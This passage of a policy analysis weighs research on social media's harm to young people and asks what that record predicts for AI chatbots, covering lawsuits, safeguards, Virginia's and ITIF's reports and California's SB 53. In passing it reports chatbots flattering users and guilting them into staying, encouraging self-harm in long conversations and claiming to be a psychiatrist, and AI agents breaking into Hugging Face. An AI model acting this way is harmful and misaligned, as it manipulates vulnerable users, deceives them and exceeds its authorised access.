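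This is probably the best single study of average harm, because it covers whole communities rather than isolated volunteers. But it looks at college students using an early version of Facebook, so it can't show how TikTok affects a 13-year-old with a smartphone.

### Experiments that paid people to log off

Economists have also paid people to give up social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers randomly assigned 27 percent to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election in return for $150. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week. Afterward, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

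Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The Facebook improvement was about a fifth of the 0.27 standard deviations that the average psychological treatment achieved in one large review.

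Meta employees were among the researchers, though the outside academics had the final word on the analysis and text. Every participant was an adult, which is a more serious limitation for judging harm to young users. The benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with those apps and not with time offline.

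Smaller experiments usually find larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (Lopes and colleagues, 2026) pooled 35 of them, with 7,160 participants, and found that cutting back reduced depressive symptoms by 0.22 standard deviations. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) found a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations across ten trials. But in a review of ten experiments reported by PsyPost, a psychology news site, 4,674 adults gave up social media completely and their mental health did not improve.

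Very short breaks from social media may explain some of the conflict between studies. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found a benefit too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch report that when other researchers reanalyzed his data, breaks of under a week made people feel worse and longer ones made them feel better, as if the participants had gone through withdrawal.

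In all these experiments, as in Project Mercury, Meta's own abandoned study, participants know whether they have quit social media and may expect to feel better, which weakens the evidence. Most of the experiments in the review by Lopes and colleagues also lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age, so they don't cover the years of use or the age group that worry parents most.

### Studies that follow children over time

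*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 studies that followed children and teenagers over time. The correlation between social media use and later depression was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Social media use therefore accounted for less than 1 percent (0.09 squared) of the differences in depression between children. The link was stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11, and weaker when researchers followed up more than a year later.

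Only about a fifth of the estimates accounted for how the children were doing at the start. Without that, researchers cannot tell whether social media made children unhappy or unhappy children used it more. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge told the Science Media Centre that the results show associations rather than definite evidence of harm, but strengthen the case for protecting children online.

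Recent studies that follow the same children closely do not agree:

- Researchers at the University of Manchester tracked 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no evidence that heavier use increased later anxiety or depression, according to The Independent's *New study challenges link between social media and mental health*.
- A Swedish team reached a similar result after following more than 3,000 young people for five years, as Pedro (2026), in *Social media and young people's mental health*, explains.
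- Nagata and colleagues followed 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10. HealthDay (2025) reported that when a child's own use rose, more depressive symptoms tended to follow.
- Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive use and depression reinforced each other in the middle teenage years, especially among girls, but compulsive use and anxiety did not.

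The Swedish study measured hours, while the American study that Dolan describes measured compulsion, such as being unable to stop. A teenager can spend hours chatting with friends without using the phone compulsively. Averages can also hide opposite effects on different teenagers. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, describes a Dutch study that questioned 479 teenagers every day for 100 days. For almost 60 percent, more use was associated with worse well-being, self-esteem or closeness to friends, while about 14 percent had a mixture of good and bad effects.

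In the Dutch study, use of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was generally associated with worse outcomes, while use of Snapchat and WhatsApp was not. Yet Snapchat's staff were receiving 10,000 sextortion reports a month. A platform can therefore show no harm on average even though some of its users are severely harmed.

| Study | Who took part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | US college students, 2000s | Facebook reached colleges at different times | Mental health 0.085 standard deviations worse |
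| Allcott and colleagues | 35,442 US adults, 2020 | Random assignment to six weeks or one week off | Emotional state 0.060 better off Facebook, 0.041 off Instagram |
| Lopes and colleagues | 7,160 people, mostly of college age | 35 pooled experiments | Depressive symptoms 0.22 lower |
| Teague and colleagues | Children and teenagers in 153 studies | Followed over time | Correlation of 0.09 with later depression |
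| Manchester researchers | 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 | Followed for three years | No evidence that use raised symptoms |

Together, these studies make it more likely than not that social media harmed young users slightly on average, and harmed girls and compulsive users more. The evidence is strongest for young adults, whom researchers have studied in experiments, and weaker for younger teenagers, the group parents and lawmakers worry about most.

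### Why official reports disagreed

In 2023 the US Surgeon General's advisory called for further limits on children's access to social media. Later that year the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise Congress, concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and warned against "overreaching the data".

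*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared these reports with the American Psychological Association's advisories. The three organizations cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1 percent of their sources overlapped.

The Surgeon General and the National Academies also put the burden of proof in different places. The Surgeon General found too little evidence to conclude that the platforms were safe enough for children, and the National Academies found too little to conclude that they had harmed the population, so both can be right. The government makes a drug company prove that a new drug is safe, but it generally lets people sell a new app until someone proves that it is dangerous.

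### Haidt and Odgers

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is Haidt's best-known critic. In a review for Nature, she called his book a tale "searching for evidence" (Odgers, 2024). She accepts that current understanding is incomplete, and she thought many of his proposals reasonable, including stricter content moderation. Haidt accepts that many teenagers benefit from social media, that depression sometimes leads to heavier use, and that the trend is harder to prove than the danger to individual users.

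Odgers disagrees with Haidt and Rausch first over cause and effect. She wrote that when studies find a link over time, it suggests that "young people who already have mental-health problems use such platforms more often" or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies she cited do not show that the effect runs only in that direction. They also say that the path from use to depression is robust. Odgers's explanation is too simple if the two-way cycle that Dolan describes is real, but the Manchester and Swedish results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the path is robust.

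Odgers's side and Haidt's also disagree about what a small average means. Odgers's side points to a review of 226 studies that found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same review found correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, which were hidden when combined with other measures. *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, adds that school programs to prevent depression have effects about as large as those of the experiments in which people cut back on social media.

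Haidt and Rausch's comparison of size is fair, but they go further than the evidence allows when they estimate that clinical depression would fall by about a third if young adults cut their use for two weeks. Lopes and colleagues, who included members of Haidt's lab, later estimated that ending all heavy use among adolescents would prevent 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. The two calculations use different definitions and assumptions, so the gap mainly shows how much such estimates depend on those choices.

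Haidt argues that studies of individuals miss the main damage. He writes in After Babel that a 12-year-old girl who spent hours on Instagram in 2011 might have felt better if she quit, because her friends were still meeting in person. By 2015 most of her friends were on Instagram, and quitting would have left her isolated. Everyone could be worse off even though no one gained by leaving alone. A 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues gives this some support. College students wanted about $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month, but would have paid to leave if most other students left too.

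Bursztyn's team measured what students wanted rather than how depressed they were. The college study by Braghieri and colleagues is a better test of harm because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, but the effect it found was modest. Haidt could answer that those students had been through puberty, when he thinks social media does the most damage, and that they did not have Facebook on their phones.

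The dispute over the trend is partly about timing across countries. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018. Better awareness of mental illness may account for some of this, but suicides rose too. Haidt and Rausch note that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories with data. The only significant improvement was in South Korea, one of the most connected countries in the world. These figures begin too late to show whether the decline started when smartphones spread.

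Odgers cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and well-being. Haidt and Rausch respond with studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among girls and women. But fast internet also brings games, pornography and news, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of social media. Haidt also argued, in a reply to Odgers in Persuasion, that her alternative explanation for the rise in mental illness among young people did not fit the facts.

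Braghieri and colleagues estimate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. If so, about three quarters of the increase had other causes, which might include later platforms. It is plausible that social media contributed to the increase, but unproven that it was the main cause.

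### What a verdict or settlement establishes

According to the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors in Los Angeles had to decide whether Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.", the young woman who sued. In California, a substantial factor need not be the only cause or even the main one. A civil jury also needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, and the agreement of nine of the twelve jurors is enough. Yuan (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, reported that this jury was split.

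The verdict is good evidence about one woman, since the jurors heard roughly a month of testimony. It is weak evidence about other users because she was not a randomly chosen user and nobody can observe how she would have fared without Instagram. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026), the verdict doesn't settle how social media affects young people's mental health.

The jury in New Mexico's child-safety case decided whether Meta had misled the public, and a company can mislead people about a small risk as well as a large one. The judge's ruling that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance comes closer to a finding about the population, because a nuisance has to affect the community, not just one person. But he applied a legal standard to one state's evidence, and Meta can still appeal.

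A settlement establishes even less about the facts. Meta admitted no wrongdoing when it settled with the states, according to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* Four of the states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion. A one-in-ten chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about $20 billion, so paying up to $18 billion would make sense even for a company that was fairly sure of winning.

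Haidt and Rausch think the civil standard is also the right one for policy. They argue that if social media is wrongly called unsafe, the main harm is that children have to wait until 16 to open an account, while the harm from wrongly calling it safe is "catastrophically high". They are right that governments can't wait for scientific certainty, but they probably underestimate the harm of making children wait. In a Pew Research Center survey they cite, 52 percent of teenagers said social media made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times, and a lonely teenager who loses that support may suffer.

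### Which claims the critics of AI self-regulation need

Critics argue that the platforms knew their products were hurting young people and that their promises did not stop it. Evidence of direct harm is enough to support this argument if the harm was common and the company could have reduced it. Haidt and Rausch themselves say it would be bad policy to withdraw a product every time one child found an unusual way to get hurt. The critics' best examples are therefore the harms that company staff had counted and traced to a feature, such as friend suggestions that introduced adults to children.

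If social media harmed young users on average, the failure of self-regulation did much more damage, since a small effect on tens of millions of users adds up to many cases of depression. Average harm would also call for different remedies, because blocking strangers' messages does little for a girl who feels worse after an hour of looking at other people's photographs. Critics can reasonably describe average harm as probable, as long as they don't claim the effect is large for every child.

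Critics of self-regulation don't need to claim that unregulated platforms caused the teenage mental health crisis. That is the weakest of the three claims, and it lets defenders respond by citing the National Academies instead of explaining why Instagram kept recommending children to predators.

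## How far the comparison with social media applies to AI

Critics of the 2026 accord use the history of social media to predict what will happen if the federal government relies on AI developers' promises. Their prediction is easiest to check for chatbots that talk to teenagers, because the users are as young as Instagram's, several of the companies are the same, and families have already gone to court. It is much harder to apply to a model that could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen.

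### How young people use chatbots

By autumn 2026 about two in three young Americans had used AI in their free time, according to Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the teenagers used it every week. The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but 36 percent of 9-year-olds and 55 percent of 11-year-olds had tried one, much as Instagram's age limit failed to keep younger children out.

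Survey estimates of how many young people confide in chatbots differ. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots, mostly for information, schoolwork and fun, and 12 percent had turned to them for emotional support or advice. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 3,500 teenagers in which 49 percent of users, or about 29 percent of all the teenagers surveyed, had sought emotional or mental health support from chatbots. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort.

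Much of the gap between the surveys probably comes from differences in their questions. One 15-year-old in Texas said that before a chemistry test he had kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, which might count as emotional support in one survey and homework in another. But even Pew's 12 percent is more than two million teenagers.

The heaviest use is on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters or imitations of celebrities. Its active users average two hours a day. Court papers list more than 2.1 million American accounts whose owners gave an age under 18, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). That count leaves out any children who claimed to be adults. Most young people are less attached to their chatbots. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 11 percent of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot". Asked which one platform they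 couldn't live without, 4 percent of respondents chose ChatGPT, while 32 percent of teenagers chose YouTube.

Researchers do not yet know whether chatbots make young people unhappier. Pupils in the JED survey who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the JED Foundation's research, cautioned that unhappy pupils might be more likely to turn to AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux and her colleagues at the University of North Carolina followed middle schoolers over time and found that those who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier. Maheux had not yet published the study when she described it. In the survey of 3,500 teenagers, 47 percent reported at least one potentially harmful interaction, but these ranged from requests for uncomfortable personal information (32 percent) to encouragement of risky behavior or self-harm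 (15 percent).

### The lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide earlier that year after forming a deep attachment to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which now employs both founders, agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and no jury weighed the evidence.

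State governments also sued Character.AI. Kentucky alleged in January that its chatbots had "preyed on children", and Pennsylvania sued in May after one of them allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

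The bankruptcy shows what can happen to a company's promises when it changes hands. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that Character.AI intends to sell its app to a new company called Smirks and Pangs for $24.7 million in cash, and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs will not get the accounts or data of users under 18. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's chief executive promised that the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. But a coalition of states objected that the contract does not oblige the buyer to honor Character.AI's privacy policies or users' requests to delete data. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported that the attorneys general asked the court on December 3 to delay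 the following week's hearing by seven days.

OpenAI faces more lawsuits and has the money to fight them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had given him detailed instructions. OpenAI answered that he had violated its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, and that this "misuse" had caused or contributed to his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company also claimed he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using the chatbot as the company had programmed it to work.

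By December 2026 a California court was handling 33 such suits together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, but also of building dependency through flattery and imitation emotion and of collecting children's data without proper consent. New Mexico won its child-safety case against Meta with a claim about misleading safety statements, so the states have a model to follow.

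In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet (which owns Google), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots' safety, what they did to limit harm to children, and what they told parents. The agency used its power to demand information for a study, and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Virginia's technology commission listed the inquiry in an August 2026 report without mentioning any result.

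### Safeguards and when they came

| Company | Safeguard | Date | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | Parents can switch off its My AI chatbot | January 2024 | No family had yet sued Character.AI, but Congress had called Snap's chief executive to testify about child safety |
| OpenAI | Parental controls | September 2025 | The Raine family had sued the month before |
| Meta | Parents can block its AI characters | Announced October 2025 | 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies in August, and the FTC had opened its inquiry in September |
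| Character.AI | No open-ended chats for users under 18 | Announced October 2025 | Garcia had sued a year before |
| OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | Early 2026 | Several more families had sued |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT can alert a contact if a user discloses suicidal intent | May 2026 | More lawsuits; the feature is for adults who opt in |

Most of these safeguards followed a lawsuit or an official inquiry, as Meta's Teen Accounts did in 2024. This order doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the changes, since a company may have been working on them already. But the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a committee hearing, noted that Character.AI checked ages and then banned minors from open-ended chats "only after" lawsuits and the death of Garcia's son. A defender of self-regulation can fairly point out that no court had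 ordered the ban and that the company lost some users because of it. OpenAI also acted within weeks, whereas Instagram did not make under-16s' new accounts private by default until 2021.

Outsiders still know little about how well the safeguards work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced its parental controls and age estimates. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT had information showing he was 15. No court has tested these claims. The feature OpenAI added the next month would not have helped him, because parts of it are only for adults, according to Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*.

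Parental controls also depend on parents using them. The California paper found that fewer than 1 percent of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools, and that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision turned on by the end of 2022. Parents are more willing to use controls built into a phone, and 47 percent said they limited screen time that way. Parents may use controls on chatbots more than they do on social networks, but a teenager might use several chatbots, each with its own settings.

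### How chatbots answer teenagers in distress

In the most useful independent test, a 2025 study, researchers posed as teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or substance use in conversations with 25 popular chatbots. Ten were general assistants like ChatGPT, and 15 were companions, which their makers market for friendship or romance.

| Measure | General assistants | Companions |
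|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | More than 80% | 22.2% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed professional help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 73.3% | 11.1% |
| Had a published policy on self-harm | 100% | 46.7% |

The figures are consistent with one conversation per chatbot for each crisis, or 75 in all, so a few different replies would shift the percentages noticeably, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Most teenagers use general assistants, which is somewhat reassuring. In a Pew survey, 59 percent used ChatGPT and 9 percent used Character.AI. But general assistants failed to name a specific service in roughly one conversation in four, and so many teenagers use them that even a low failure rate affects a lot of people.

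Short tests may also make chatbots look safer than they are, because some research suggests that safeguards weaken in long conversations. A 2026 study examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that heavy chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 percent of cases and helped or encouraged it in almost 10 percent. These rates do not apply to ordinary users, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm. But the cases show how badly long conversations can go, and a brief test would probably miss such failures.

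Common Sense Media rates the chatbots of Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" for young people. It campaigns on children's safety, so its standards may be strict. No regulator publishes a rating that parents could use instead.

### Virginia's report and ITIF's warning

In August 2026 Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science published JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study that state legislators had requested while considering two chatbot bills. The commission drew three lessons from social media:

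1. Companies' voluntary commitments had been "largely ineffective" at dealing with harm.
2. Scientific evidence alone could not provide policy solutions in time.
3. A lack of public information had delayed action.

The commission supported its first lesson with research and press reports that platforms' safeguards repeatedly failed to work as intended. It took no measurements itself, and it could not show how teenagers would have fared under binding rules. But its finding agrees with the European Commission's tests of social networks and with the report on Instagram's broken safety tools. The commission acknowledged that nobody has shown that chatbots cause harm across the population. It still recommended legislation because it considered the most extreme cases serious enough and thought the companies had not shown enough commitment to proving their products safe.

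The commission also argued that, since the leading companies had voluntarily introduced safeguards, such safeguards are evidently technically feasible and a legislature could require them.

The same month, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank usually wary of new technology rules, published a warning against treating chatbots like social media, though not in direct response to Virginia's report. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argued that legislators were "transplanting ineffective social media approaches", meaning age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. In her view, these measures invade adults' privacy, raise First Amendment problems, are easy for children to get around, and cut children off from support available at any hour.

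Ambrose is arguing about which rules to write, and she offers no evidence that self-regulation protected children on social media. She accepts that recent suicides and violence show "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", and she supports laws that make companies refer suicidal users to crisis services. She also wants the industry to agree on shared standards that build on OpenAI's age estimates and Meta's rules for teenagers. Virginia's commission recommended neither a ban on minors nor a particular way to check ages, so the two reports agree more than their conclusions about social media suggest.

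Ambrose and the commission disagree about which chatbots a law should cover. Ambrose wants to regulate companion chatbots separately, and the test of 25 chatbots supports her, since companions did far worse than the others. The commission wants rules for all chatbots. It cites a British survey in which 79 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion and 78 percent named ChatGPT as their preferred one. A law limited to products marketed as companions would not have covered most of that use.

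Ambrose opposes rules against sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a study in *Science* found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. But people also chose to keep scrolling on Instagram, so their preference is poor evidence of safety. The commission cites an experiment with 3,000 people in which uncritical praise from AI made dealing with other humans feel like more effort. Ambrose's stronger objection is that sycophancy is hard to define in law, because a polite reply can look much like a flattering one.

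The main problem with her reliance on parents is low uptake, which one of her proposals would partly solve. A parent would mark a child's device once as belonging to a minor, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. That would work for far more families than separate settings in each chatbot.

### Where AI resembles social media and where it does not

| Feature | Social media | AI | Effect on the comparison |
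|---|---|---|---|
| The companies | Meta, Google, Snap and X | All four or their owners offer chatbots, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew up outside social media | Closer for chatbots than for AI as a whole |
| Holding attention | Advertisers pay for extra time | Some chatbots hold users for hours, but every reply costs the company money | Partly alike |
| Private knowledge of harm | Companies kept internal research secret until leaks and trials | Companies hold the chat logs and most test results | Alike |
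| Research | Unsettled after two decades | Few long studies, and the products keep changing | Alike |
| Section 230 | Blocked many lawsuits for years | Generally thought not to cover a chatbot's replies | Different |
| Published risk findings | Few until leaks | Regular risk reports and incident disclosures | Different, mainly for frontier risks |
| Calls for regulation | Meta's chief asked for some rules in 2019 | Several chief executives ask for binding ones | Slightly different |
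| Speed of the gravest harm | Gradual | Possibly sudden | Very different |
| State laws | About 19 years after Facebook opened | Within three years of ChatGPT's release | Different |

**The business of holding attention.** Four of the six corporate groups in the FTC's inquiry, all but OpenAI and Character.AI, own a large social network. Virginia's commission found that chatbots also use design features much like those that kept teenagers on social media. A chatbot may end each answer with another question, or say something like "I'll miss you" when a user tries to leave.

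Chatbot companies have less to gain from long sessions, however. An extra hour on Instagram earns Meta advertising money at almost no cost, while an extra hour of chat uses computing power. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day, and the company still went bankrupt. Advertising in chatbots would make their developers' incentives more like Meta's, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill in March 2026 to ban it.

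Leaving a chatbot is also easier than leaving social media in one way. A teenager who quits Instagram may lose touch with friends who stay, but people don't use Character.AI to talk to their friends. Some users grieve when a chatbot's personality changes, though, so attachment to the chatbot can keep people using it even without pressure from friends.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Meta never volunteered its own figures on teenagers' problematic use of Instagram. But OpenAI published its estimate two months after the Raine family sued the company, and the estimate covered users of all ages. Frontier developers also publish more about hacking and biological weapons than about children.

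Even honest companies cannot speed up research much. Chatbots from 2022 and 2024 behave so differently that older findings may no longer apply. In one trial, a chatbot built to treat depression and anxiety improved symptoms after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. JCOTS quotes the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who warn that companies in several fields have exploited slow science "to delay accountability".

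Section 230 protects a platform from liability only for other people's words. A chatbot writes its own replies, and the law treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content as a provider of it. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) therefore reports general agreement that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, also said in 2023 that it should not. A company could still argue that a model only rearranges what others wrote or produces what the user asked for, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

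This is probably the most important legal difference from social media. The first individual's case against social media companies did not reach a verdict until 2026, whereas Garcia's case got past its early stage seven months after she filed it and settled within fifteen months.

Even without Section 230, developers have other defenses. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product". If courts agree, families could no longer claim that the design was defective and would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. The early rulings also settle less than they might seem to. When a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss a suit over a man who had killed his mother and himself, he was answering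 OpenAI's objection that the case duplicated one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

States began passing laws specifically about social media only around 2023, while New York and California passed chatbot laws in 2025 and sixteen states did so in the first seven months of 2026. Trump's order against state AI laws may have helped steer legislators toward chatbots, because it made an exception for child safety. The companies' behavior has changed less than their chief executives' public statements. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's bill after its sponsors made changes that industry representatives had requested, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

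### Which harms the precedent helps to predict

The history of social media is most useful for harms that reach a minority of young users while the product keeps making money, such as emotional dependence, sexual conversations with minors, bad answers to suicidal teenagers and misuse of children's data. The company can see these harms in its own records long before anyone else, and its customers are mostly satisfied. Safeguards for chatbots have also tended to arrive after lawsuits, as they did at Meta, and outsiders have had to find the gaps in them. The comparison gives little indication of how much the average teenager will suffer, which researchers have not settled even for social media.

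Both sides can cite this part of the record. After Character.AI's settlement, Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy nonprofit, said that people had "only just begun to see the harm" that unregulated AI would cause (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned against "moral panic" and argued that past debates about media had often overstated the harm (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support*, 2026). Thierer's point is fair for the typical child, but Hinkle is talking about the worst cases, several of which are already in court. A defender of light regulation could add that existing law has caught up with chatbots in a few years. That is a good argument for letting families sue but a weaker one for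 trusting the companies' promises, because the companies mostly acted under legal pressure.

Hacking by AI agents is much less like anything on social media. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company that could investigate and complain, and OpenAI soon admitted what had happened. These conditions do not guarantee safety, but they make it harder for a developer to ignore the problem for a decade.

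The comparison with social media is weakest for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. Social media harmed people gradually, so researchers, journalists and courts could eventually respond. A defender of self-regulation can argue that a company which tolerated unhappy teenagers might still take great care over a disaster that could destroy it. A critic can answer that delay would matter far more in a catastrophe, because a verdict ten years later would be useless. Neither argument depends on the history of social media. The safety record of nuclear operators and the AI developers' own record of weakening their promises to pause are better evidence of how AI developers would handle such a risk.

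## Making the promises binding: the proposals and the record of such rules

In February 2026, Anthropic was able to withdraw much of its promise to pause because it could change the promise on its own. Supporters of legally backed commitments want to make such withdrawals harder without having legislators decide how to build a safe model. Each company would write its own safety plan, and the law would require it to publish the plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Stronger versions also require the company to admit auditors.

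Supporters call this "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led for Governor Gavin Newsom. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the case in detail in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. A law that forces companies to disclose what they know gives legislators evidence for better rules later. Two contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined the industry, Cuéllar at Anthropic and an adviser, Dean Ball, at OpenAI.

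Suppose a company's plan promises to test every model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to add certain safeguards before releasing any model that exceeds a threshold. The law doesn't prescribe the test or the threshold, so the company can switch to a better test next month. But if it releases a model that exceeds the threshold without those safeguards while the plan is in effect, it has broken the law. A state prosecutor doesn't have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers and affect their choices, as the Federal Trade Commission must in a deception case.

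Mandated transparency is a good answer to the complaint that early rules lock in the wrong practice. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

The approach does less to address the race between companies. Each company has to keep only its own plan, so one that promised little has few obligations, and a careful developer still can't count on its rivals to be as careful.

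### California's SB 53

Newsom signed the first law of this kind, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must:

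- publish and comply with a framework describing its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses in-house, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
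- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report problems, and not retaliate against them

The duty to report on in-house use covers the period before a model's release, when no system card exists. But the summaries filed under that duty are confidential, as are the incident reports. Starting in January 2027, the public will get only a yearly digest with the companies' names removed.

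Employees can go to court themselves over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under the act. For the large ones the fine is low. If breaking the plan gains a company G, the fine is F and the chance of getting caught is q, a company that cares only about money will break the plan whenever

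G > q × F

A company that would earn $50 million by skipping a month of safeguards would keep $49 million after the penalty, even if the state were certain to catch it. The law therefore relies on publicity, employees who speak up and the risk of other lawsuits.

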